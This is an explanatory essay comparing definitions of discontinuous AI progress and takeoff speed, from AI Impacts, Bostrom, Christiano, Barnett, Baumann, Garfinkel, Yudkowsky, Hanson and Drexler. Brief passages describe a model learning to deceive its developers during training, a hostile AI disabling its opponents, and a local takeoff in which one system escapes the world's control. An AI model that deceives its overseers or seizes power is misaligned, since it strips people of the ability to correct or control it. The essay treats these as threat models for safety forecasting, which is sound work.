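# Discontinuous progress in AI capabilities: definitions and evidence

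## What discontinuous progress means

Discontinuous progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is progress that jumps above its past trend. The usual definition comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what people would have expected from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. The paper's example is computer chess, where the top program's rating on a Swedish list had climbed fairly steadily for years, then rose in 2007 by as much as it would previously have risen in a bit over five years.

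Most of the AI systems discussed here are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training. In training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program does well on example data. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, and developers have made much of their progress by using more of it. Researchers test finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. The frontier is the best performance that any system has reached by a given date, and most charts of AI progress plot it against time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, does this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), where its standard series includes only models that beat every earlier release when they came out.

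The definition also depends on trend extrapolation, which means drawing a curve through past results and extending it to predict the next one. Choosing the curve takes judgement. Suppose a metric reads 10, 20, 40 and 80 in four successive years, and then 160 in the fifth. The last reading is on trend if the metric was expected to keep doubling. But a straight line from the first reading to the fourth predicts a gain of about 23, so the actual gain of 80 amounts to nearly three and a half years of progress in one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly follow some other shape, favours the exponential in doubtful cases, and revisits the choice at each new data point. That is reasonable, but a discontinuity is still relative to a particular metric and a particular curve, so people who disagree about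 either can disagree about whether the same release was discontinuous.

AI Impacts deliberately excludes some jumps. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this measure but is uninteresting. Very narrow metrics have a similar problem. When a company releases an operating system update, the number of people using that version jumps, while the number using any operating system barely changes. The number of users of a new AI model behaves the same way, so it would be a mistake to read much into it. Catching up doesn't count either. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected gain overnight, it has only returned to its trend.

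### Steps and cliffs

Mathematicians use "discontinuous" differently. A function is continuous at a point when its values nearby approach its value at that point. *Discontinuity of a function*, a page of course notes from Gonzaga University, calls a function discontinuous at a point of its domain where this fails. The standard example is the Heaviside step function, which is 0 before some moment and 1 from then on.

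The mathematical definition of discontinuity is a poor test for AI progress. A record stands until a system beats it, so a graph of the best performance to date is flat between records and jumps at each new one. By this definition every record is a discontinuity, including those that matched expectations. A commenter on Kulveit's *Continuity assumptions*, an essay about how intuitions about continuity shape disagreements over AI safety, pointed out that nobody built a continuum of systems between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the useful question is how large the steps are.

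A curve can be continuous in the mathematical sense and still rise abruptly. The S-shaped logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−kt)), with t in years, is continuous for every value of k, but with k = 1000 it climbs from 1% to 99% of its height in a little over three days. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to vastly greater ability, and even the most abrupt takeoff anyone has described could follow a continuous function. This is why Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, a wiki page on the debate, warns that "continuous" does not carry its mathematical meaning in this debate.

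Another commenter on Kulveit's essay proposed a stricter notion, Lipschitz continuity. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that |f(t) − f(s)| ≤ L·|t − s| for every pair of times t and s, so no stretch of the curve is steeper than L. This is closer to what people worry about, since it rules out arbitrarily steep rises. But it only limits how fast progress can go, and can't be used to tell whether progress departed from its earlier course.

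### Break, steepness and calendar time

Arguments about AI tend to use "discontinuous" to cover three separate questions: whether progress breaks from its earlier curve, how steep the curve is (with or without a break), and how much calendar time the whole process takes.

Whether progress is discontinuous, how steep it is, and when it will reach a given stage are separate questions. A metric that has doubled every six months for ten years has risen steeply without a break. A metric can also jump far above its trend and then grow so slowly that the stage people care about is still decades away. Steepness alone does not determine when that stage arrives, because the timing also depends on how far there is to go.

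The standard terms obscure these distinctions. People have long used "slow takeoff" for the view that progress will be smooth, but *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. One plausible reason is that AI systems that become useful to researchers gradually would start speeding up research earlier, so the later stages would arrive sooner. Some people say "continuous" instead of "slow", but *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that this word hides what the two camps believe, since the "continuous" camp may also expect very rapid change, only with slightly less rapid change before it. Some writers define takeoff by economic output or calendar time rather than by the shape of the curve, and others care less about the best system's ability than about diversification, the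 growth in the number and variety of systems.

### Jumps and accelerations

Even the first question, whether there is a break, can be answered "yes" in two quite different cases. Suppose a metric stands at 100 and has gained 2 units a year since records began.

Suppose a metric stands at 100 and has been gaining 2 units a year. In case A, it gains 10 units at once and then goes back to gaining 2 a year. In case B, it doesn't jump, but it starts gaining 6 a year instead of 2. Case C is a different metric, also at 100, which has always gained 20 a year and still does.

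| Years after the change | Old trend | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 112 | 106 | 120 |
| 2.5 | 105 | 115 | 115 | 150 |
| 5 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 200 |

Case A is a jump, a one-off rise in level. At the old rate of 2 units a year, its 10-unit gain would have taken five years, so the metric moves five years ahead of its old schedule and stays five years ahead. Case B is an acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate. After one year it is two years ahead of schedule, which might be mistaken for noise, but after five years it is ten years ahead and the lead is still growing. Case C is fast and continuous. It gains 10 units every six months, as much as A's jump, but a straight-line extrapolation from past data would have predicted those gains.

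*Jolting Technologies* (2025) puts the same ideas in the notation of calculus. If C(t) is capability at time t, the first derivative C′(t) is the rate of improvement, and the second derivative C″(t) is the rate at which that rate changes. A jump is a sudden increase in C itself. In case B, C has no jump, but C′ goes from 2 to 6.

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. A metric that doubles every year gains more units each year than the year before, so C″ is always positive. But its growth rate is constant, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. Epoch AI therefore takes logarithms before looking for an acceleration in the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On a logarithmic scale, an acceleration appears as an upward bend in the line.

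AI progress could also accelerate gradually, if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI Impacts notes that this feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that if the steps sped up enough, it would feel much like one to the people living through it.

AI Impacts' measure detects jumps more readily than accelerations, so a finding of "no large discontinuity" is compatible with a very large change in the rate of progress. If two surprisingly fast results come in a row, AI Impacts begins a new trend at the third point, and later results have to beat the new, faster rate to stand out. With one reading a year, case B would register two results about two years ahead of schedule and then nothing, even though the rate had tripled. Land speed records are a real example. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress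 investigation* (2015), the rate of progress rises from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but no record is more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series. Splitting the series into several shorter lines produces four discontinuities of more than ten years, the largest of 25 years.

A jump and an acceleration can also happen together. The same investigation found that a superconducting material discovered in 1987 put the record temperature for superconduction 140 years ahead of trend, and that the record's yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin around then. Something similar may have happened in AI with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On three of the four metrics that Epoch AI examined, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The line for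 reasoning models started with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted any single metric nearly as well, though, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a jump.

It takes time to tell a one-off jump from a lasting increase in the pace of progress. In the table, cases A and B both stand at 115 after two and a half years, so a person who looked only then could not tell them apart. Todd faced this problem in 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when he assessed Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in only two. This would be a one-off if Anthropic had been lagging and had caught up, or if it had raised its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring later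 progress forward without making the next model come any sooner. The faster pace should continue if models were learning general skills that make longer tasks steadily easier, or if AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the one-off explanations more likely but ruled out none of the four. Because one data point could not settle the question, he proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases also came in above trend.

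Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on the horizontal axis. If a developer uses several years' worth of growth in compute on a single model, the result may appear as a jump on a chart against time but not on a chart against compute. Kulveit similarly observes that the advance of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that play the board game Go, looks much less abrupt when plotted against the effort put into learning.

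### What depends on the answer

Much of the interest in these distinctions comes from worry about whether people would have time to deal with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can.

Smooth progress does not guarantee warning. A break shortly before AGI would be hard to miss, so it would alert people, though possibly too late to be of use. Steep progress without a break would also alarm people, because the world would be visibly changing around them. But if progress is smooth, gentle and long, people may get used to each change and never notice the point at which they should have acted. Once people do notice, what matters is the calendar time left before the first dangerous system, and a break can shorten it. Among the reasons to care about discontinuities, *takes on takeoff* lists a shorter gap between warning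 and catastrophe and more difficulty in coordinating a slowdown.

Whether developers can correct mistakes depends mainly on whether there are systems of intermediate ability to learn from. Kulveit imagines developers who test a large model throughout its training on tasks designed to reveal deception. If ability grows continuously, the model cannot go from being hopeless at deception to deceiving undetectably in one training step, so for a while it will attempt to deceive and do it badly, and the developers can learn from that. A discontinuous jump would skip this period. Safety methods that worked on the weaker systems may also fail on the stronger ones, and *takes on takeoff* adds that their earlier success could leave people with a false sense of security. Kulveit cautions that even if progress is continuous, people may be too slow to use the feedback if the whole process takes a few weeks,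 unless systems just short of AGI can do much of the corrective research for them.

The third worry is that one company or government gets so far ahead that nobody else can stop it. AI Impacts suggests that this arguably requires a large discontinuity. A discontinuity at AGI or just before it would leave the leader with no close rival, whereas one many years earlier would give everyone else time to catch up. But a large discontinuity seems unnecessary if progress is fast enough. A developer that can keep its work secret for a few months might build a commanding lead through smooth progress if most of that progress happens in those months. If the same progress takes many years, rivals will probably have systems nearly as powerful, and the leader will find it much harder to pull ahead.

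## How the main writers define sudden AI progress

Most definitions of sudden AI progress are definitions of takeoff, and they differ in what they measure and in the start and end points they use. Matthew Barnett collected a dozen of them in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), because people arguing for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Several entries are mainly about how many systems take off together, including the dispute between the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, and Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services. The rest are mostly about the speed of progress or the shape of its curve.

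### Bostrom's clock time

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a system takes to go from roughly human level to strongly superintelligent, meaning vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he called a takeoff fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. These categories leave out a takeoff of three weeks. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let developers test slightly more powerful systems one after another.

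Applying this definition requires dating both endpoints, which is hard. Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, especially doubts the starting point. He expects machines to keep a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people, as when programs were superhuman at chess and Go but lacked common sense. The first system to match people at every intellectual task would then have just fixed its worst weakness, and would already be far ahead of people at most other tasks. If that's right, AI reaches "human level" at the end of the transition, and Bostrom's measurement starts after most of the change has happened. The second endpoint is also unclear because, as Ajeya Cotra of the blog Planned Obsolescence points out, it is hard to say how "super" a superintelligence must be without naming something it can do in the real world.

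Another criticism of measuring takeoff in calendar time is that it leaves out how much people can get done in that time. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by the amount of useful work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) that humanity can do before takeoff ends. If the tools that lead up to human-level AI made every computer scientist 100 times as effective, a one-month takeoff would leave room for more than eight years of work at the old pace. This measure is closer to what people want to know, but useful work is much harder to measure than time.

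Bostrom's definition also makes no reference to past progress, so a fast takeoff need not be a discontinuity.

### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow or fast takeoff based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. The test doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as human-level AI.

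The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because three years of 3% growth followed by a year of 100% growth multiply output by 2.19 over four years. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, while at 3% a year doubling takes more than 23 years.

Suppose yearly growth rises from 3% to 100% over eight years, and output starts at 100:

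| Year | Growth | Output at end of year | Multiple over the last four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | |
| 3 | 8% | 117 | |
| 4 | 13% | 132 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 21% | 160 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 34% | 214 | 1.98 |
| 7 | 55% | 332 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 100% | 663 | |

Output first doubles within a single year in year 8. In the four years before that, it grew by a factor of 1.13 × 1.21 × 1.34 × 1.55, or about 2.84, so takeoff is slow. If growth had instead stayed at 3% until the year it reached 100%, output would have grown by a factor of only 1.03⁴, or about 1.13, in the previous four years, and takeoff would be fast.

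Those cases are very different, but a small change in growth can move a takeoff from one category to the other. If year 7 is deleted from the table, growth goes from 34% straight to 100%. The preceding four years then multiply output by 1.98, just short of doubling, so this takeoff counts as fast, even though anyone living through it would have seen growth speed up for six years.

Christiano's test also has a longer-range version, in which an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied this version to estimates of past world output and found only two apparent cases of a fast takeoff. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having first doubled over any 4,000-year period, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture.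 Estimates for such early dates are very rough. The later record is more informative, and by this test even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff would therefore have no precedent in the last 5,000 years.

The test has no result if output never doubles within a year. Barnett calls this "no takeoff", meaning roughly that growth never reaches a very high rate, perhaps 30% a year. Someone could still eventually build a superintelligent computer in that case.

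### Is world output the right thing to measure?

World output is a convenient measure because statisticians already track it, but AI could improve steadily for years while its part of the economy is too small to affect the total. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy with one part driven by AI and another by everything else. The AI part grows faster and eventually takes over, but it has no major effect on total output until just before AI becomes transformative. A gradual technological change would then count as fast by Christiano's test.

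In a reply evidently by Christiano, he worked through the case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output. With human output growing 3% a year, the sums come out like this:

| | AI output triples every year | AI output grows fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|
| AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, as a share of human output | 97% | 32% |
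| Growth in total output over the previous four years | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Verdict | Slow | Fast |

The dividing line is a little above threefold growth a year. AI output follows a smooth exponential in both columns, so the test's result depends on how steep the AI curve is compared with the rest of the economy, not on a break in AI's own progress.

When he wrote his reply, Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year, but he expected the real world to be slower than the model. One reason was complementarity, meaning that people and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. One commenter said complementarity was low enough to ignore in practice, but agreed that a slow takeoff would be likely otherwise. In his reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with most of that probability on cases close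 to the line between fast and slow.

He also conceded that some reasonable ways of measuring output would probably give a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how much value they assign to AI research. Price indices cause a similar problem, because they can almost completely hide a thousandfold difference in what AI can do. If a fixed basket of goods costs 100 and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper, the basket then costs 55, and the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI instead made that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket would cost just over 50, and the same income would buy about 2 times as much.

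Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on AI Impacts' study of past doublings, has a more basic objection, which is that output could still be on trend when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He cares most about this point of no return. Different advances in AI would probably cause the point of no return and any acceleration in output, and each effect has its own delay. A new technology may take years to spread through the economy, while a hostile AI system might only need to disable its opponents, which could take much less time.

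Kokotajlo's historical example, European colonialism, shows that power can shift a long way before economic growth speeds up. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. It was already fairly clear that European institutions would shape much of the world. But world output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that other analogies could support different conclusions, and I would not put much weight on a single one.

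According to Kokotajlo, Christiano answers that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy within months or years, before anyone builds a much better version. This seems plausible for software but less so for anything that needs a factory or a permit. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange about the doubling test, Yudkowsky says that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up most of the remaining time, so designing it in an hour would hardly help. He mainly expected world output to grow about 5% a year until an AI system abruptly killed everyone. In that case output might never double within a year, unless the machines' later activities count as world output.

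Cotra suggests watching physical technology instead. The measure is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, fields such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI automated all their intellectual work. In the classic fast view, AI systems spend some months improving themselves while physical technology barely changes, and then produce centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. In the slow view, physical technology speeds up earlier, because AI can improve itself quickly only after robots have automated chip production and the rest of its supply chain. Even in this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. Cotra's measure uses the same unit as AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities, years of past progress, and should show a technological upheaval before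 output statistics do.

### Barnett's continuous takeoff

Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) defines a takeoff as continuous if the development of powerful AI roughly follows the path that people would have predicted by extrapolating past progress. This is the reverse of AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity, and it doesn't depend on how long the takeoff lasts. To test whether a takeoff was continuous, someone would have to choose a metric, write down its trend in advance and check whether powerful AI arrived at roughly the point expected from that trend.

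Barnett's example of continuous but rapid progress is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method of producing images. In 2014, GANs made crude black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018, they made nearly photorealistic ones. Researchers achieved this by adding small improvements and more computing power to each other's work, and no project leapt far ahead of the others. Progress would have been discontinuous if someone had used GANs to produce high-definition video in late 2019, when Barnett was writing.

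Barnett treats "on trend" and "no project leaps ahead" as the same condition, but either can hold without the other. If every developer adopted a new method in the same month, the whole field could jump above the trend together. A leader could also pull away while progress stays on trend, as in Barnett's own example of rifles. They improved gradually over decades, but the countries that could manufacture them still gained a large military advantage over those that could not.

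Some of Barnett's readers objected that "gradual" or "incremental" would be a better word, since a continuous function can still rise steeply. He also noticed a deeper problem with his definition, which is that it gives different answers for the same event depending on how far back the data go. Output grew much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated growth in the nineteenth. By that standard the Industrial Revolution was a discontinuity. But on a curve fitted to the last 10,000 years, with growth that keeps accelerating, it can look like a continuation of the trend. Christiano's test avoids the choice of how far back to look, but only by fixing a more or less arbitrary ratio of four years to one.

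### Baumann's share of the economy

Baumann proposes measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to go from contributing 10% of the world economy to contributing 90%. He excludes ordinary software and automation because they don't make their own decisions. To see whether the transition speeds up, he would compare the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90%. His definition requires only a time series of AI's share, so nobody has to identify the first AGI. It works equally well for one dominant system or thousands of small ones.

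In the model where AI output triples every year and human output grows by 3%, AI's share rises from 10% to 90% in a little over four years. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, this takes just under three years. Christiano's doubling test puts these two cases in opposite categories. Baumann's measure seems more sensible because it describes them as differing by about 16 months. It can also detect transitions that the doubling test would miss, such as one in which AI replaces human workers while total output stays flat.

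AI's share of the economy is difficult to calculate when people and AI systems work closely together. Laws or customs might also keep AI out of most jobs even if it could do them. In that case, Baumann suggests using the share of the economy that AI could take over if people deployed it. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also considers what AI could do. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected this to take about three years and expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

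Baumann also questions whether takeoff should be measured in calendar years. World output currently doubles about every 20 years, so he counts each doubling as 20 years of "economic time", however quickly it happens. In the growth table above, the four years before the 100% year contain about one and a half doublings, or 30 years of economic time. A year of "political time" is the amount that power and values shift in an average year today. He thinks takeoff could well be quite fast in calendar time and much slower in economic or political time. These measures are useful if institutions speed up along with the economy, but parliaments and courts that keep working at their present pace will have only four years to respond.

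### Garfinkel's split at AGI

When people say "hard takeoff", it is often unclear whether they mean a jump that produces AGI or extremely rapid change once AGI exists. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) calls the first a "sudden emergence" and the second an "explosive aftermath". Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines a sudden emergence as a period of mostly inconsequential AI systems followed by a jump to extremely capable ones.

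A sudden jump to AGI and rapid improvement after AGI can each happen without the other. A company might leap from weak systems to AGI and then have to wait for new chip factories before improving it further. Or AI might improve at a predictable pace for decades, become fully general, and then improve enormously within weeks. Bostrom starts timing when AI reaches human level, so his definition covers only the progress after that point, while Christiano's test mostly concerns the progress before it. Christiano says in Yudkowsky and Christiano that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, not after.

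In an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel described a sudden scenario, the "brain in a box", in which a single system suddenly becomes vastly more capable in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. He doubted that we should expect jumps that large. He contrasted this with a gradual emergence, in which AI systems taken together can do a few more of the things people do each year. Individual systems also become more general, more independent and able to pursue longer tasks. Eventually one system can do everything a person can, but by then other systems already outperform people at most tasks, and some have transformed parts of the economy.

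One could judge whether AGI emerged suddenly by how much the best systems mattered in the few years before it. This is easier than identifying the exact day AGI arrived, which might not mean much if progress was gradual. But the test also requires a way to measure how much a system matters. A system that can do most jobs but that hardly anyone uses is consequential if judged by its abilities, but not if judged by its effects.

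### The argument over "slow" and "smooth"

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which weaker AI systems transform the world before the strongest ones exist. AI's large effects therefore begin sooner than in a fast takeoff, and he headed part of his 2018 essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Astral Codex Ten goes further, arguing that a "slow" takeoff is in some sense necessarily faster than a "fast" one because the slow curve is higher at every point.

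Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because it assumes that superintelligence becomes reachable at the same date on both curves, while people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come further in the future. In his view, the correct graph shows the slow curve starting to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and peaking later.

A small example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose AGI requires 20 years of research at today's pace. If AI gives researchers no help until the end, AGI arrives in 20 years. In a smooth takeoff, where AI raises the pace of research by 10% a year, it arrives in about 11 and a half. But if the people who expect a smooth takeoff also think AGI requires 60 years of research at today's pace, they should expect it in a little over 20 years, even with the same help from AI. Smooth progress brings AGI forward if its difficulty stays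 fixed, but people who expect smooth progress needn't expect AGI earlier than their opponents do, because they may also think it is harder to build.

Writers have proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", "soft" and "hard", or "gradual" and "sudden". These terms are better because they don't suggest a distant date, but they can still mislead. Suppose AI's ability rises smoothly with training compute, transformative AI requires 3 × 10³³ calculations, and superintelligence requires 10³⁴. A developer whose compute grows a bit more than threefold a year would get from the first to the second in one year. The takeoff would be smooth but very short, and it might be decades away because both thresholds require enormous amounts of compute.

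People also disagree about where to draw the line between any pair of opposites, such as "fast" and "slow." Some would call a takeoff of six months slow, while others would use the word only for one lasting more than ten years. Naming a start, an end and a number of months or years is usually clearer.

### One scenario under each definition

Suppose AI improves along its long-run trend for ten years. From the start of year 4, AI systems could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and they change scientific research and warfare. But regulators keep them out of most of the economy, and world output grows by 3% a year. At the start of year 9, a system matches people at every intellectual task, and at the start of year 11, a strongly superintelligent one follows. Regulators then relent. Output doubles during year 11 and doubles twice more by the end of year 14, while AI's share of the economy rises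 from 10% to 90%.

| Definition | What it measures | Start | End | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Calendar time | Roughly human-level AI | Strong superintelligence | Moderate (2 years) |
| Christiano | Growth of world output | No fixed start | First one-year doubling | Fast (1.13-fold growth in the previous four years) |
| Barnett | Fit with past progress | No fixed start | Powerful AI | Continuous |
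| Baumann | AI's share of the economy | 10% | 90% | 4 calendar years, or 60 years of economic time |
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks AI could automate | 20% | 100% | 5 years |
| Garfinkel, sudden emergence | Importance of AI before AGI | Before AGI | AGI | No |
| Garfinkel, explosive aftermath | Pace of change after AGI | AGI | No fixed end | Yes |

Christiano's verdict depends more on the regulators than the others do. If they had allowed enough AI to raise growth to 19% a year from year 7 to year 10, output would have doubled in those four years and the takeoff would be slow by his test. The AI systems could be identical, and Bostrom's and Barnett's verdicts would stay the same.

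## One dominant system or many different ones

Sudden progress in AI could mean that the best system gets much better, that one system learns to do many more tasks, or that many new kinds of system appear. Each can happen without the others. Suppose ten companies each sell a program for one task, such as translation or reading X-rays, and each program scores 60 out of 100 at its task.

| What happens next | Best score | Most tasks one program can do | Kinds of program |
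|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 1 | 10 |
| The translation program improves to 95 | 95 | 1 | 10 |
| The translation program learns the other nine tasks, scoring 60 at each | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Ninety more companies start selling programs for ninety new tasks | 60 | 1 | 100 |

AlphaZero gained range in this sense, because it learned chess and shogi as well as Go. A gain in range can also reduce variety. If one program comes to do ten jobs and customers stop buying the nine specialised programs it replaces, the number of kinds of program falls from ten to one.

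Most writers, including AI Impacts, Barnett and Christiano, use "discontinuous progress" to mean a sudden gain in AI's abilities or in its effects on the economy. Yudkowsky and Hanson argue mainly about whether one system will dominate, which depends on how far ahead the leader is and how quickly others can copy it. Few writers use the term to mean a sudden growth in the variety of systems.

### Yudkowsky's local takeoff

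Yudkowsky's scenario, often called "foom", is a local takeoff, in which a single AI system quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. He proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, where a system uses each gain in ability to improve itself further. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he later suggested that a local takeoff could happen without recursive self-improvement.

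*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode. Suppose each improvement makes r further improvements possible. If r is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in total and then progress stops. If r is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. Progress at a moderate, steady pace requires r to stay very close to 1, and Yudkowsky thinks diminishing returns are unlikely to be exactly strong enough to keep it there. Computers improved exponentially while people did the research, and he would find it odd if the improvement stayed exponential once computers were doing the research.

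This seems to be an argument about speed rather than dominance. r could exceed 1 for the AI industry as a whole, with every company using the others' improvements. Progress would then explode without any one system outstripping the rest. A local takeoff also requires a system's improvements to help that system far more than they help its rivals.

In their debate on the subject, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company called UberTool. Hanson supposed that its costs might fall so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of such a large return might justify investing, but he asked what would convince anyone that the chance was even that high. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains.

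Hanson has argued that machine intelligence, in the form of software copies of human brains, could make the economy double in size within months. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether one project or a small group of projects would get far ahead of the others.

### Lumpy innovation

Hanson calls innovation "lumpy" if it arrives in a few large pieces rather than many small ones. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Hanson's description of a typical local explosion, in which a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI software architecture, applies it to its own system, and makes rapid gains. If innovation usually comes in small pieces, any team is unlikely to find an innovation that large.

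Hanson set out his evidence in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In every academic field, he said, the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives have also improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total improvement. One reason is that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well. He accepted that the Go program AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

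The citation evidence is weak because citations only cover ideas that other researchers knew about, and a local takeoff would probably start with one that a company kept secret. The locomotive record is more relevant because it measures performance. But AlphaGo is a problem for Hanson's argument, because if jumps that large are normal in computing, one just before AGI might be enough to give a single company a large lead.

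Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. Hanson gives the example of a technology that is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance that it arrives next year is 1 in 200, which he thought high enough to justify some preparation. If it depends on 100 breakthroughs in a row, each taking two years on average, it will probably take about 180 to 220 years and will almost certainly not arrive next year. The same reasoning applies to much shorter waits.

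By 2023, Hanson's case against a local takeoff had three parts. *What are reasonable AI fears?* quotes him as saying that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A local takeoff would seem to need all three. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But a commenter pointed out that the first two go together, since an AI that could improve itself would both have broad effects and advance quickly. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would be 1%.

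### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a future he calls Comprehensive AI Services, in which no single system needs to be generally intelligent. Companies can automate the tasks of AI research, such as designing and testing programs, one by one. As they do, AI technology improves faster, and AI services cover more and more of what people want done, including the development of new services. A person who needs a new kind of program can then ask for one, so the collection can eventually do almost anything, even though each program in it does a limited job.

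Drexler's model includes recursive improvement, so progress could be extremely fast, but the improvement is spread across many companies and programs instead of concentrated in one. He also thinks that AI agents able to rewrite themselves extensively would become less useful as they became easier to build. The world would probably already have superintelligent services by the time anyone built one.

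In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson distinguishes his own argument, which is about innovation, from Drexler's, which is about tasks. A group of tasks forms a lump if splitting it among several services would be much less efficient than giving it to one. Innovation can be lumpy when tasks are not, since a single company could make a huge discovery and sell it as a thousand narrow services. Conversely, many companies could reach general-purpose systems through small steps at about the same time.

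Drexler's critics mostly doubt that tasks divide well into separate services. Rohin Shah, quoted on Overcoming Bias, expected services to come first because they need less computing power, but a single general system to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. In image recognition and language, systems that learned a whole task had beaten systems that people assembled from parts. Another critic argued that if many services need similar abilities, it is more efficient to combine them. Peter McCluskey considered the search for a cure for cancer. Drexler wants people to break such a goal into smaller ones and check each, which might delay the cure by hours or by months. A delay of months would be a strong incentive to use a single agent instead.

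Hanson replied by comparing software to companies. Firms buy a great deal from each other because coordinating everything internally is expensive, yet Marx expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, and many people found this plausible. Hanson thinks people make the same mistake about software when they imagine a vast program with little internal structure. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to have parts, but one company could still own all of them.

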